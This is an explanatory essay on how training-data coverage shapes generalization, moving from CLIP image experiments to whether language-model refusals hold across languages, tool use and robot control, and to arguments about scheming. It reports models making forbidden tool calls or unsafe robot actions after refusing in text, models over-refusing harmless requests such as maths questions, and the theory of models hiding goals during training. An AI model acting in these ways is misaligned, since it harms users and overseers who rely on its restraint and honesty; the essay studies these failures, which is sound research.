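# What Domain Contamination in Training Data Implies for How AI Goals and Safety Behaviour Generalize

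## What domain contamination is and what the image experiments showed

Domain contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the same kind of input as a test that is supposed to be new to it. The term comes from computer vision. In the early 2020s, image models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures recognised objects in sketches, cartoons and paintings far better than earlier models, and many researchers read this as a general ability to cope with unfamiliar kinds of images. But the web is full of sketches, cartoons and paintings, and when researchers removed those pictures from the training data and retrained the models, much of the ability disappeared.

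The same worry applies to language models, where the stakes are higher. Developers train chatbots and AI agents to refuse harmful requests, be honest and stay within the limits users set, but these systems then meet situations nobody foresaw. If good behaviour in a new kind of situation requires training data that included that kind, a model with an excellent record in familiar situations may be unreliable elsewhere. Gaps in the data matter less if good behaviour extends beyond the training examples. Image experiments cannot settle this for refusals, values and goals, but they are unusually well controlled, and the debate about language models uses vocabulary from them.

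A domain is a family of inputs that share a style or setting. Photographs and sketches are two domains of images; for a language model, chat conversations and tool-using tasks would be two domains. Training coverage is the range of domains and situations in a model's training data. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in some respect that matters. This is a matter of degree, and the term is vague unless one specifies how the input differs. For example, a pencil drawing of a dog differs from a million dog photographs in style but hardly at all in subject.

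Coverage can come from either of two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a language model learns to predict text from across the web, and an image model may learn to match pictures with captions. Post-training uses much less data. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen outputs that earn a high score, and this turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Refusals, such as declining to help build a weapon, come mostly from post-training. A developer who left a situation out of post-training therefore cannot conclude that the model was never trained on it, because the pretraining data may contain many examples.

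### CLIP and the near-copy explanation

Most of the image work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. The user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each candidate label and picks the label whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's.

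The usual benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, nearly all photographs. Researchers had built test sets that keep its objects but change the style, among them ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions). Models trained on ImageNet did badly on these tests, while CLIP did well. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the candidate explanations one at a time. They found that the choice of training images mattered a great deal, while the number of images, the use of language and the training objective mattered little. This left open which feature of the images mattered, because a web-scale collection differs from ImageNet in many ways. One difference might be that it contains images like those in the tests.

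In sample contamination, the crudest form, the training data contains copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned web images that independent groups use to train their own versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate there, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's own training set. The model's accuracy also rose with similarity to the training data, from 35% on sketches with no close match to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate.

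This correlation does not establish causation, so the team tested the effect of removing similar images from the training data. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, then deleted every image in a 200-million-image version of the web collection that was more similar to the test image than that. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed about 8.3 million images. CLIP trained from scratch on the remainder scored 44.78% on the sketches, down from 50.21%. For ImageNet-R, the same procedure removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.48%. These losses are real but small, since a model trained only on ImageNet, with equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score roughly 14% on the sketches.

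Near-copies therefore explain only a little of CLIP's success, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that other properties of the training data, such as its scale and diversity, must explain the rest. They also noted a gap in their test, because deleting pictures that resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. They did not try to delete all sketches because they could not say where the domain ends, for example whether it includes a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

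### Taking out a whole style

A year later, an overlapping team decided that a rough border between domains was good enough. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains duplicates of particular test items, from domain contamination, where it contains other items in the same style. A collection with a million sketches but no copy of any test sketch has only domain contamination. This was true of the cleaned 2023 collection. By the team's count, at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, their word for sketches, paintings, clip art and the like.

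To separate the styles, one annotator sorted 19,000 random web images into natural, rendition and ambiguous. Pictures that kept fine-grained texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time. The team then trained classifiers on these labels and set them so strictly that 98% of the images they accepted in a validation set belonged to the right class. This excluded most of the web collection as uncertain and left two clean datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The standard test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 images that the annotator checked in ImageNet-R, supposedly all renditions, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous.

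Using these, the team trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images each, changing only the mixture. Accuracy on the cleaned tests, averaged over five natural and seven rendition test sets, was as follows.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
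| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Swapping 13 million photographs for renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and reduced accuracy on natural images by less than one point. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the swapped collection differs from LAION-Natural only in the renditions added and the photographs removed, whereas the random web sample differs in several ways, including a large share of ambiguous pictures. In a separate comparison, models trained only on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equal-sized web samples on most rendition tests, whether the collections held 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for larger collections, which is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

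In their abstract they go further and call CLIP's robustness on such tests an "illusion". This is a bit strong. A score of 17.81% is poor, but blind guessing among 200 or more labels would give well under 1%, so a model that had seen almost no renditions still carried something over from natural images. They also added renditions step by step to fixed sets of natural images. Natural images alone were an inefficient way to teach a model to recognise renditions, but models that had started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

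The 13 million renditions came from the general web collection, so they presumably included drawings of the objects in the tests as well as drawings of other things. The swap therefore leaves it unclear whether any gain came from learning what drawings are like in general or from having already seen drawings of the tested objects, such as dogs.

### Style, object and the combination of the two

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested these possibilities separately. They worked at a much smaller scale, starting with captioned ImageNet photographs and adding pictures in five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (fast doodles of a few lines). For each style, they trained CLIP under several conditions and tested how well it identified fifteen kinds of object, such as banana, penguin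 and traffic light, in that style, choosing among 345 labels. They kept the total training size roughly constant for each test style, except that the photographs-only set was slightly smaller.

| Test style | Natural images only | Plus the four other styles | Plus the test style, other objects only | Plus the test style, tested objects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 19.5% | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |
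| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Painting | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographic | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

Adding images in four other styles, none of them sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. That is a little over two fifths of the way to the 44.3% reached by a model that had seen the tested objects as sketches. Results on clip art were similar, but accuracy on paintings did not improve with the other styles. So the benefit depends on which styles are added and how close they are to the test style. When the team added styles one by one, clip art and paintings produced most of the gain on sketches, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

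Generalization failed on Quickdraw. Its images are learnable, as the 51.5% shows, and a model trained on doodles of other objects named about half of the doodles of those objects correctly. But it named only 1.7% of the doodles of the fifteen held-out objects. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles through intermediate features and neurons that overlapped less with those for other styles. They suggest that it had built a partly separate route for doodles, which its knowledge of penguins from photographs never reached. The measured differences in overlap are modest, so this mechanism is plausible but not established. The researchers did rule out the distance between the final embeddings of doodles and other styles as the explanation, because removing the style from the captions brought those embeddings closer without improving accuracy.

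The oddest result is that a model that had seen sketches of 330 other objects did slightly worse on sketches of a banana than a model that had seen no sketches at all, 28.1% against 30.1%. One would expect the partial exposure to help. The gap is not much larger than the variation between runs, so I would not draw conclusions from it without the follow-up.

The gap is barely larger than the variation between runs and would prove little alone, but the follow-up is more convincing. The team suspected the model had learned that a sketch always shows one of the 330 objects it had seen as sketches, all of which were among the possible answers. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects outside the answer list, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Training on sketches helped once it no longer taught the model this false rule.

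This also helps make sense of the 2023 result. Deleting the closest matches to the test sketches left CLIP with photographs of the tested objects and millions of drawings of other things, and CLIP may have kept most of its accuracy by combining the two. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but say it needs further checking. Their experiments used base collections of between half a million and about ten million images, far fewer than CLIP normally trains on.

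### What later training can add

In all the experiments so far, the model learned everything in one stage. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied a two-stage setup closer to how developers build language models. Researchers take a pretrained CLIP, train it further on labelled pictures in several styles (fine-tuning), and test it on a style left out of the fine-tuning. The scores of many published methods for this task had been rising, and the team wanted to know whether the methods were improving or merely gaining more from pretraining.

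The experiments tested two predictors of accuracy. The first, a test picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, predicted accuracy only weakly. The second was the closeness, before any fine-tuning, between the embedding of a picture and the embedding of its correct label. This measures how well the model had learned to match the two during pretraining, and it predicted accuracy after fine-tuning very well. The paper calls this measure "alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment.

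The team then split five standard test collections at a fixed alignment score. The best single method scored 84.7% on the well-learned pictures and 57.1% on the poorly learned ones. Two features of the design inflate that contrast. Alignment is close to the quantity CLIP uses to classify, so the split partly sorts pictures by whether the pretrained model already found them easy. The team also set the cut-off at the point where accuracy starts to climb, a choice they describe as somewhat subjective. Some of the pictures are also hard even for a model trained on the target style, which dropped from 91.0% to 75.8% across the split. The fairer figure is how far the best method fell short of that model, which was 6.3 points on the well-learned pictures and 18.7 on the others.

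Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalize. Their results are slightly more favorable to later training than that. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model scored 79.0% on the half of the data where pretraining had done well and 48.1% on the half where it had done badly. The best method added 5.7 points to the first score and 9 to the second. Plain fine-tuning, with nothing to keep the model near its starting point, lowered both scores, to 71.1% and 47.0%. Later training can therefore extend what pretraining taught, but careless later training can also erode it. Either way, the models still did worse on the images that pretraining had failed to teach.

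### Distortions that the web hardly contains

If web-scale data has contaminated the old tests, the obvious remedy is a test that the web does not contain. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, added blur, noise and compression artefacts to clean photographs. These distortions no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar images, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six replacements that are meant to be too strange to occur there. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical line segments, and the others cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, shift parts of it as in a corrupted file, or impose a checkerboard of light and dark. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new pictures are further from the LAION data than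 ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with about 40, though no such measure can show that nothing like them was ever on the web.

The team tested 58 vision models on these pictures, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, on a subset. The task was to sort objects into 16 broad classes at five levels of distortion. Nineteen people did the same task in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall. They did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, and scored about the same on the other three, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The models and the people made mistakes on different pictures, which suggests that they were using different cues.

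This is the best evidence in the image literature against the simple view that models handle only what they have met in training, but it has limits. The objects were all familiar (dogs, boats, chairs) and only the surface was new. The models also lost accuracy on the distorted pictures, even though they beat people who had 2.5 seconds per picture. When the team fine-tuned one large model on pictures with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The information was already in the pictures, and the model could use much more of it after this training. Li and colleagues ran the test to prove that their benchmark was solvable, but it also shows how much even a strong model gains when its training data covers the distortions.

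### The claim that these results support

In image classification, the evidence indicates that a model's accuracy in a given style depends heavily on whether its training data contained that style, and especially on whether it showed the tested objects in that style. When the style is missing, variety in the rest of the data recovers some of the lost accuracy. The amount ranges from a large part to almost none (as with doodles), and nobody can yet predict it from a list of what the data contains. A high score on a test that looks new is therefore weak evidence of generalization until someone has checked the training data for the test's domain as well as for copies of the test images.

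All of these experiments measure whether a model labels images correctly, and none involved refusals, values or goals. A low score shows a failure of skill. The experiments don't test for goal misgeneralization, the failure that worries people most about AI agents, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

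## The view that refusals and values hold only where training data reached

The image results invite an inference about language models. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Image models trained on web data coped with unfamiliar styles largely because the web had already shown them those styles.
2. Language models learn safety behaviour by the same kind of process, in which training adjusts a network to fit examples.
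3. Safety training covers far fewer kinds of situation than the pretraining that gives a model its skills.
4. So there are many situations in which a model has the skill to do harm but no training to hold back, and its safety behaviour should lapse there.

The image experiments support only the first step, and with a reservation, because variety in the rest of the data recovered part of the lost accuracy. They don't test the claim that refusals come from the same kind of process. That claim is true of the algorithm, but learning to decline a request is different from learning to name a drawn banana, and post-training starts from a model that already understands a great deal of language. The experiments don't test the claim about the reach of safety data either, but it is easy to check. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites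 a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

The conclusion also goes beyond the image experiments, which measured only skill. Under this view, a model keeps its skill in some situations because pretraining covered them, but loses its restraint there because post-training did not. Evidence for this difference has to come from language models, and nearly all of it concerns refusals.

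The idea of such a split dates from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which named two causes of failure in safety training. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a request brings a model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this as the claim that a model's general abilities come from extensive data and generalize well, while safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to its patterns. If this is right, refusal should weaken as a request's form becomes less like those used in safety training, as long as the model can still carry out the request.

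### Languages

Languages are a natural test of this view because models can often use languages in which they received little or no safety training. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages and had another model judge whether each answer gave unsafe help. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave unsafe help on none of the English originals but on 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern, with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation, while Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. English results are therefore a poor guide to results in other languages, though not every model showed a large gap. The translated versions also varied the wording of each request, so the differences may not be due to language alone.

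The results for individual languages from a smaller Olmo model, with 7 billion parameters, fit the argument better than the averages do. The model gave unsafe answers fairly rarely in French (8.5%) and Chinese (10.2%), even less often in Welsh (4.1%) and Armenian (5.4%), and most often in languages such as Korean (38.6%), Thai (35.9%) and Slovak (35.0%). Safety training may have reached French, while the model's Welsh may be too poor for it to give much help of any kind. In Korean and Slovak, the model may be fluent but have little training to refuse. This is a guess until someone measures the model's fluency in each language alongside its refusals.

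### Tool calls and robot arms

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can issue tool calls, which are structured commands that move money, change a record or run a program. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, once in plain chat and again with tools available. They counted how many of the requests a model refused in chat led the same model to make an unsafe tool call, one that broke a fixed rule, for example by transferring money without the required approval.

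| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The last row makes Command R look better than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so they differed in wording as well as setting.

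A safety reminder in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, lowered the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, compared with neutral instructions. These two models therefore seem to have had the restraint already, but often did not show it when they had tools. Measurements of the models' internal activations support this. Earlier work had found that chat models represent refusal largely along a single direction in these activations, and Gupta and colleagues estimated that direction from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five models, activity along it dropped when tools were present. In all five, lower activity predicted an unsafe call, with a score between 0.76 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented between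 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, so the weakened signal is only part of the explanation.

Stronger models show a related split between words and actions within a single run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, over 17,420 runs. All six sometimes refused in words while also making a forbidden tool call, and this happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorized. The result is less serious than it sounds because most scenarios used adversarial framings and the researchers judged the text by the model's final reply. A model that opened a confidential record, saw its contents and then declined to go further would therefore count as a case.

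Robot control is the setting least like chat. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five unsafe tasks. One was to stab a doll, and the others were everyday instructions made dangerous by the object involved, such as putting a pressurized can on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, and 84% when a system prompt told them that they controlled a robot and asked for a plan. In simulation, they refused 25% when they wrote code for the robot and 19% when they steered its gripper directly from camera images. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of those six were also tested with joint control, where they refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request,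 refused none of the physical trials.

There were only five tasks, each with one wording, so the exact percentages would probably shift with a different set. But every model showed the drop from text to action, and it is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

### What a model learns when it learns to refuse

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusal is itself an odd habit, rather than a sound one with limited reach, as the argument so far assumes. They collected answers from two safety-trained models to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. For Llama 3 8B, half the answers to harmful instructions began with the same phrase.

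The team then trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal, a fixed irrelevant sentence, or a response written for the particular request. The model learned the fixed refusal and the irrelevant sentence about equally fast, reproducing either almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps, even on harmful requests held out of training. Learning to refuse in a set phrase therefore looked much like learning to produce an arbitrary string whenever a request seems harmful. Zhang and colleagues call such a response an outlier mode, a narrow pattern that is easy to learn, easy to overwrite, and has little connection to the rest of what the model can write.

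To test the overwriting, they trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions, varying only the answers to the harmful ones, and then continued training on 10,000 harmless instructions. With fixed refusals, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% during the harmless training. With answers that explained why the particular request was harmful, it rose from 35% to 61%. The other two models followed the same pattern. The explanatory answers reduced the loss of safety, but it was still large. They also proposed predicting durability from how improbable the safety answers are under the original model. This measure correlated with the loss of safety at 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 overall, so it is a rough guide.

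The fixed refusal spread immediately to harmful requests the model had never seen, at least to those from the same collection. But later training could remove it, even when that training contained nothing harmful. This weakness came from how the model stored the behaviour, and adding more kinds of harmful request would not obviously fix it.

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of each harmful request in a safety dataset, leaving harmless requests that kept much of the original wording. A version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these before safety training. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training that mixed in ordinary helpful answers. The 71% fell to 45% as the team reworded the harmless requests to be less like the training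 examples. The model had learned to refuse partly in response to incidental features of the harmful requests, such as the activities they mentioned.

Their remedy supports this diagnosis. With about 22,000 general harmless examples mixed into its training, the model refused 96% of a standard set of school mathematics questions. With just 248 harmless examples that shared the incidental features of the harmful ones, it refused 1%. Safety weakened somewhat, with compliance on one set of harmful requests rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the stock refusal sentence. Varying its wording reduced false refusals, and training on the explanation alone, without a refusal sentence, reduced them further.

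If a model refuses partly on surface features, it should also fail to refuse when a harmful request lacks them. Grammatical tense may be such a feature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the question in 2025 in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, and *PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes such failures to safety data made up mostly of present-tense requests. This explanation is plausible and matches the over-refusal results, but the evidence for it is thinner than that on languages or tools.

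Over-refusal counts against a simple version of the coverage argument. A model that declines arithmetic after safety training has wrongly extended refusal far beyond its examples. How refusal generalizes depends on which features of the examples the model learned to associate with it, and a list of the situations in the training data does not show which features those are.

### Adding the missing languages

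If a lapse comes from missing coverage, adding the missing data should repair it. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this, and also whether the repair spreads to languages left out of the training. They trained open models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, starting from one set of harmful requests. They then tested the models on a different set in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which never appeared in the safety data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe help.

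| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 left-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The left-out languages gained almost as much as the trained ones. Some have close relatives in the training set, which would make transfer easy: Bosnian is close to Croatian, and Galician to Portuguese. But Apertus also improved from 13.7% to 1.7% on Basque and from 13.7% to 1.3% on Georgian, which have no close relatives there. The languages that remained weak were mostly African. Apertus went only from 12.4% to 9.7% on Zulu, while on Yoruba, which was in the training data, it went from 26.7% to 1.2%. For most languages, the model did not need safety training in that language, though for a few it probably did.

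The gains came with drawbacks. Llama's score on the school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Olmo refused 19.8% of the harmless requests in languages other than English, up from 2.7%. Olmo's figure may overstate the damage, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how well refusal training in English carries over to other European languages. They took versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other people had removed, and retrained them to refuse using either English examples or examples in twelve European languages. For the 70-billion-parameter model, English training cut unsafe answers in the six lower-resource languages from 69% to 9.1%, and training in all twelve cut them to 0.8%. The large model's results support the paper's conclusion that English is insufficient, but the 8-billion-parameter model gave 3.3% unsafe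 answers after English training and 6.0% after training on the full set. The full set also had twelve times as many examples, so the experiment varied quantity and language together. Because the models could refuse before their refusals were removed, the retraining may have restored an old behaviour more than it taught a new one.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also found that how far such training generalizes depends on the model. After safety training only in high-resource languages (those with abundant digital text), Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers to 1.16% of requests on one multilingual test. Qwen3 8B did so for 5.88% of requests on the same test and 23.39% on another.

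A likely reason refusal training transfers across languages at all is that a model uses much the same internal mechanism for refusal in each. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction computed from a language in which the model is at least partly safe also controls refusal in many others, while one computed from a language in which the model is strongly unsafe does not reliably control refusal in any language.

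Translation may be an easy case, though. A harmful request in Slovak calls for the same response as its English original, so the model only has to recognize it. For an agent, the safe way to act can change with the task, and Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this makes safety harder to generalize even when the training data covers the same tasks. Their theory concerns a simple mathematical system that an agent steers. Let K(Q) be the best way to steer it when the task is Q. They compare how sharply K can change with the task, measured by its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible value of

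‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks. A large constant means that two similar tasks may need very different behaviour, so practice on one teaches little about the other. Under certain technical conditions, they prove that the constant can be arbitrarily larger when the agent must also withstand disturbances than when it can ignore them.

They then trained two kinds of agent, a simulated drone and a Llama 3.2 model that handled customer records, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably worse. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, and the language model experiment covered only one small model and one set of office tasks. Still, if the result holds more widely, safety would need denser coverage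 in the training data than skill does.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the coverage argument can say that refusal is the shallowest thing safety training teaches, and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues are good support for this. If a refusal is close to a memorized string, its fragility is weak evidence about values such as honesty or about an agent's goals, which no stock phrase could produce. Defenders can reply that developers train and test refusal more than any other safety behaviour, so the others should generalize worse, but this assumes that the amount of training is what matters. In the same experiments, the fixed refusals and the explanatory answers used the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and the explanatory answers lasted longer. A value that draws on what pretraining taught about harm or honesty might therefore generalize further than a refusal does. Refusal data cannot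 settle this, and work on harmful conduct by agents, such as Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, is more direct evidence.

Refusal also carries over to many requests that were not in the training data. The sixteen left-out languages are one example, and agents trained to stay within an authorized limit are another. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), this training reduced profitable violations on 24 new tasks, under new wordings of the permission, and when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. The agents also used wider permissions when given them, so they had not simply become more cautious.

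Saying that these new cases were close enough to the training data to count as covered would fit any result, because a case could be called covered if refusal transfers and not covered if it fails. The image researchers avoided this problem by deciding in advance what counted as a sketch, deleting the sketches from the training data and retraining from scratch. The refusal experiments changed only the later training and left the pretraining data as it was, and that data may already have contained Basque discussions of crime. Their results show that safety training does not need to include every language, but not how much of the transfer depends on what pretraining had covered.

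Another objection is that a model may lapse because it misunderstands the situation, even if its values are intact. The robot experiments partly support this. In transcripts of the physical trials, Sun and colleagues found that the most common failure was misperception, as when GPT-6 Sol mistook the doll for a bag. In other trials, a model named the object correctly but did not work out the danger. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in text.

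Missing information cannot fully explain the failures, because the simulated agents did no better when the prompt told them what every object was. Given the same list of objects, models asked for a plan in text refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples, while the agents steering the gripper never refused it. So the models had the relevant knowledge and did not use it while acting. Whether that counts as a failure of values depends partly on how the term is defined, since a person who forgets to think about a hazard is careless but not necessarily malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a model that understood what it was doing and did it anyway. It refused in text to stab the doll, but in three physical attempts it identified the object as a doll and stabbed it. However, stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and both Claude models had agreed to it in text every time a user asked.

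The objection is weaker for tool calls, because the harm lay in the request itself and Gupta and colleagues counted only requests that the same model had already refused in chat.

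## The view that pretraining makes wrong generalization unlikely

Critics of the coverage argument think it is a mistake to start from what post-training left out, because a language model has been trained on a large part of the web before its developers teach it to refuse anything. That text is full of people's judgements about what is cruel, illegal, dishonest or rude. If pretraining has taught the model these concepts, post-training only has to connect the model's behaviour to them, and they apply to many situations that no safety dataset mentions.

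Some of these critics want to rule out lapsed refusals and, above all, scheming (also called deceptive alignment), in which a model behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a goal of its own.

### Understanding before goals

David Wheaton puts the chance that scheming emerges by default in a transformative AI system below 1%. His argument depends on the order in which a model acquires four properties. A schemer must pursue goals, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, understand what its developers want, and know that it is in training. Without that understanding, it would have no reason to pretend to share their goals. Scheming becomes a risk if a model settles on a different goal before it understands what its developers want, because it then has a reason to hide that goal.

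Wheaton argues that pretraining makes this order unlikely. Pretraining scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better on a later one, and nothing pushes it toward long-term goals. Most web text also contains no information about the model's own circumstances. But to predict that text, the model must understand what it means to follow an instruction or respect an ethical limit. It therefore starts post-training with the concepts of good conduct but without long-term goals, and the easiest way to improve its score is to aim its behaviour at concepts it already has.

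The model's understanding of what its developers want need not be perfect. If it aims at a slightly mistaken version of their wishes, it can't be deceiving them, because it has no separate idea of those wishes that it could pretend to share. Training also corrects the mistake wherever it leads to a bad answer. By contrast, a model that wants paperclips and also understands its developers can immediately start pretending to share their wishes.

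This correction depends on distinguishing cases, situations in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different actions. Without them, training cannot favour one goal over the other. Wheaton expects a diverse training set to contain them, and finds it hard to imagine a rival goal that would match the intended one across all of it. The image experiments make this easier to imagine, because one of Kempf and colleagues' models seems to have learned an unintended, false rule about sketches that fitted all its training data. A rival goal would likewise have to match the intended one only in the situations that training reached.

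Wheaton limits the argument to domains with large amounts of pretraining data and names robotics as a possible exception. That reservation was sensible, because models that refused in text often complied when they controlled a robot arm. Those trials aren't evidence of scheming, though, and his argument doesn't address other failures, including models that manipulate people just to earn a high training score.

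### Counting the possible goals

The best-known argument for expecting schemers comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. It is a counting argument, a type that *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes in general terms: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to goals, it goes roughly like this:

1. A model with almost any long-term goal could score highly in training by scheming.
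2. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score highly.
3. So more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than are not.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all while agreeing with the 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of those ways give wrong answers to the remaining problems. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but such networks do generalize.

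Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work the essay cites, found such solutions by rewarding networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new items, where an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope argue that the error is in the move from step 3 to step 4, which treats every possible network as equally likely. They also argue that a goal is a summary of a pattern in a system's behaviour, not a slot inside the model that training fills with one of many possible contents. They therefore think the way to predict a model's goals is to look at the behaviour its training data illustrates. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

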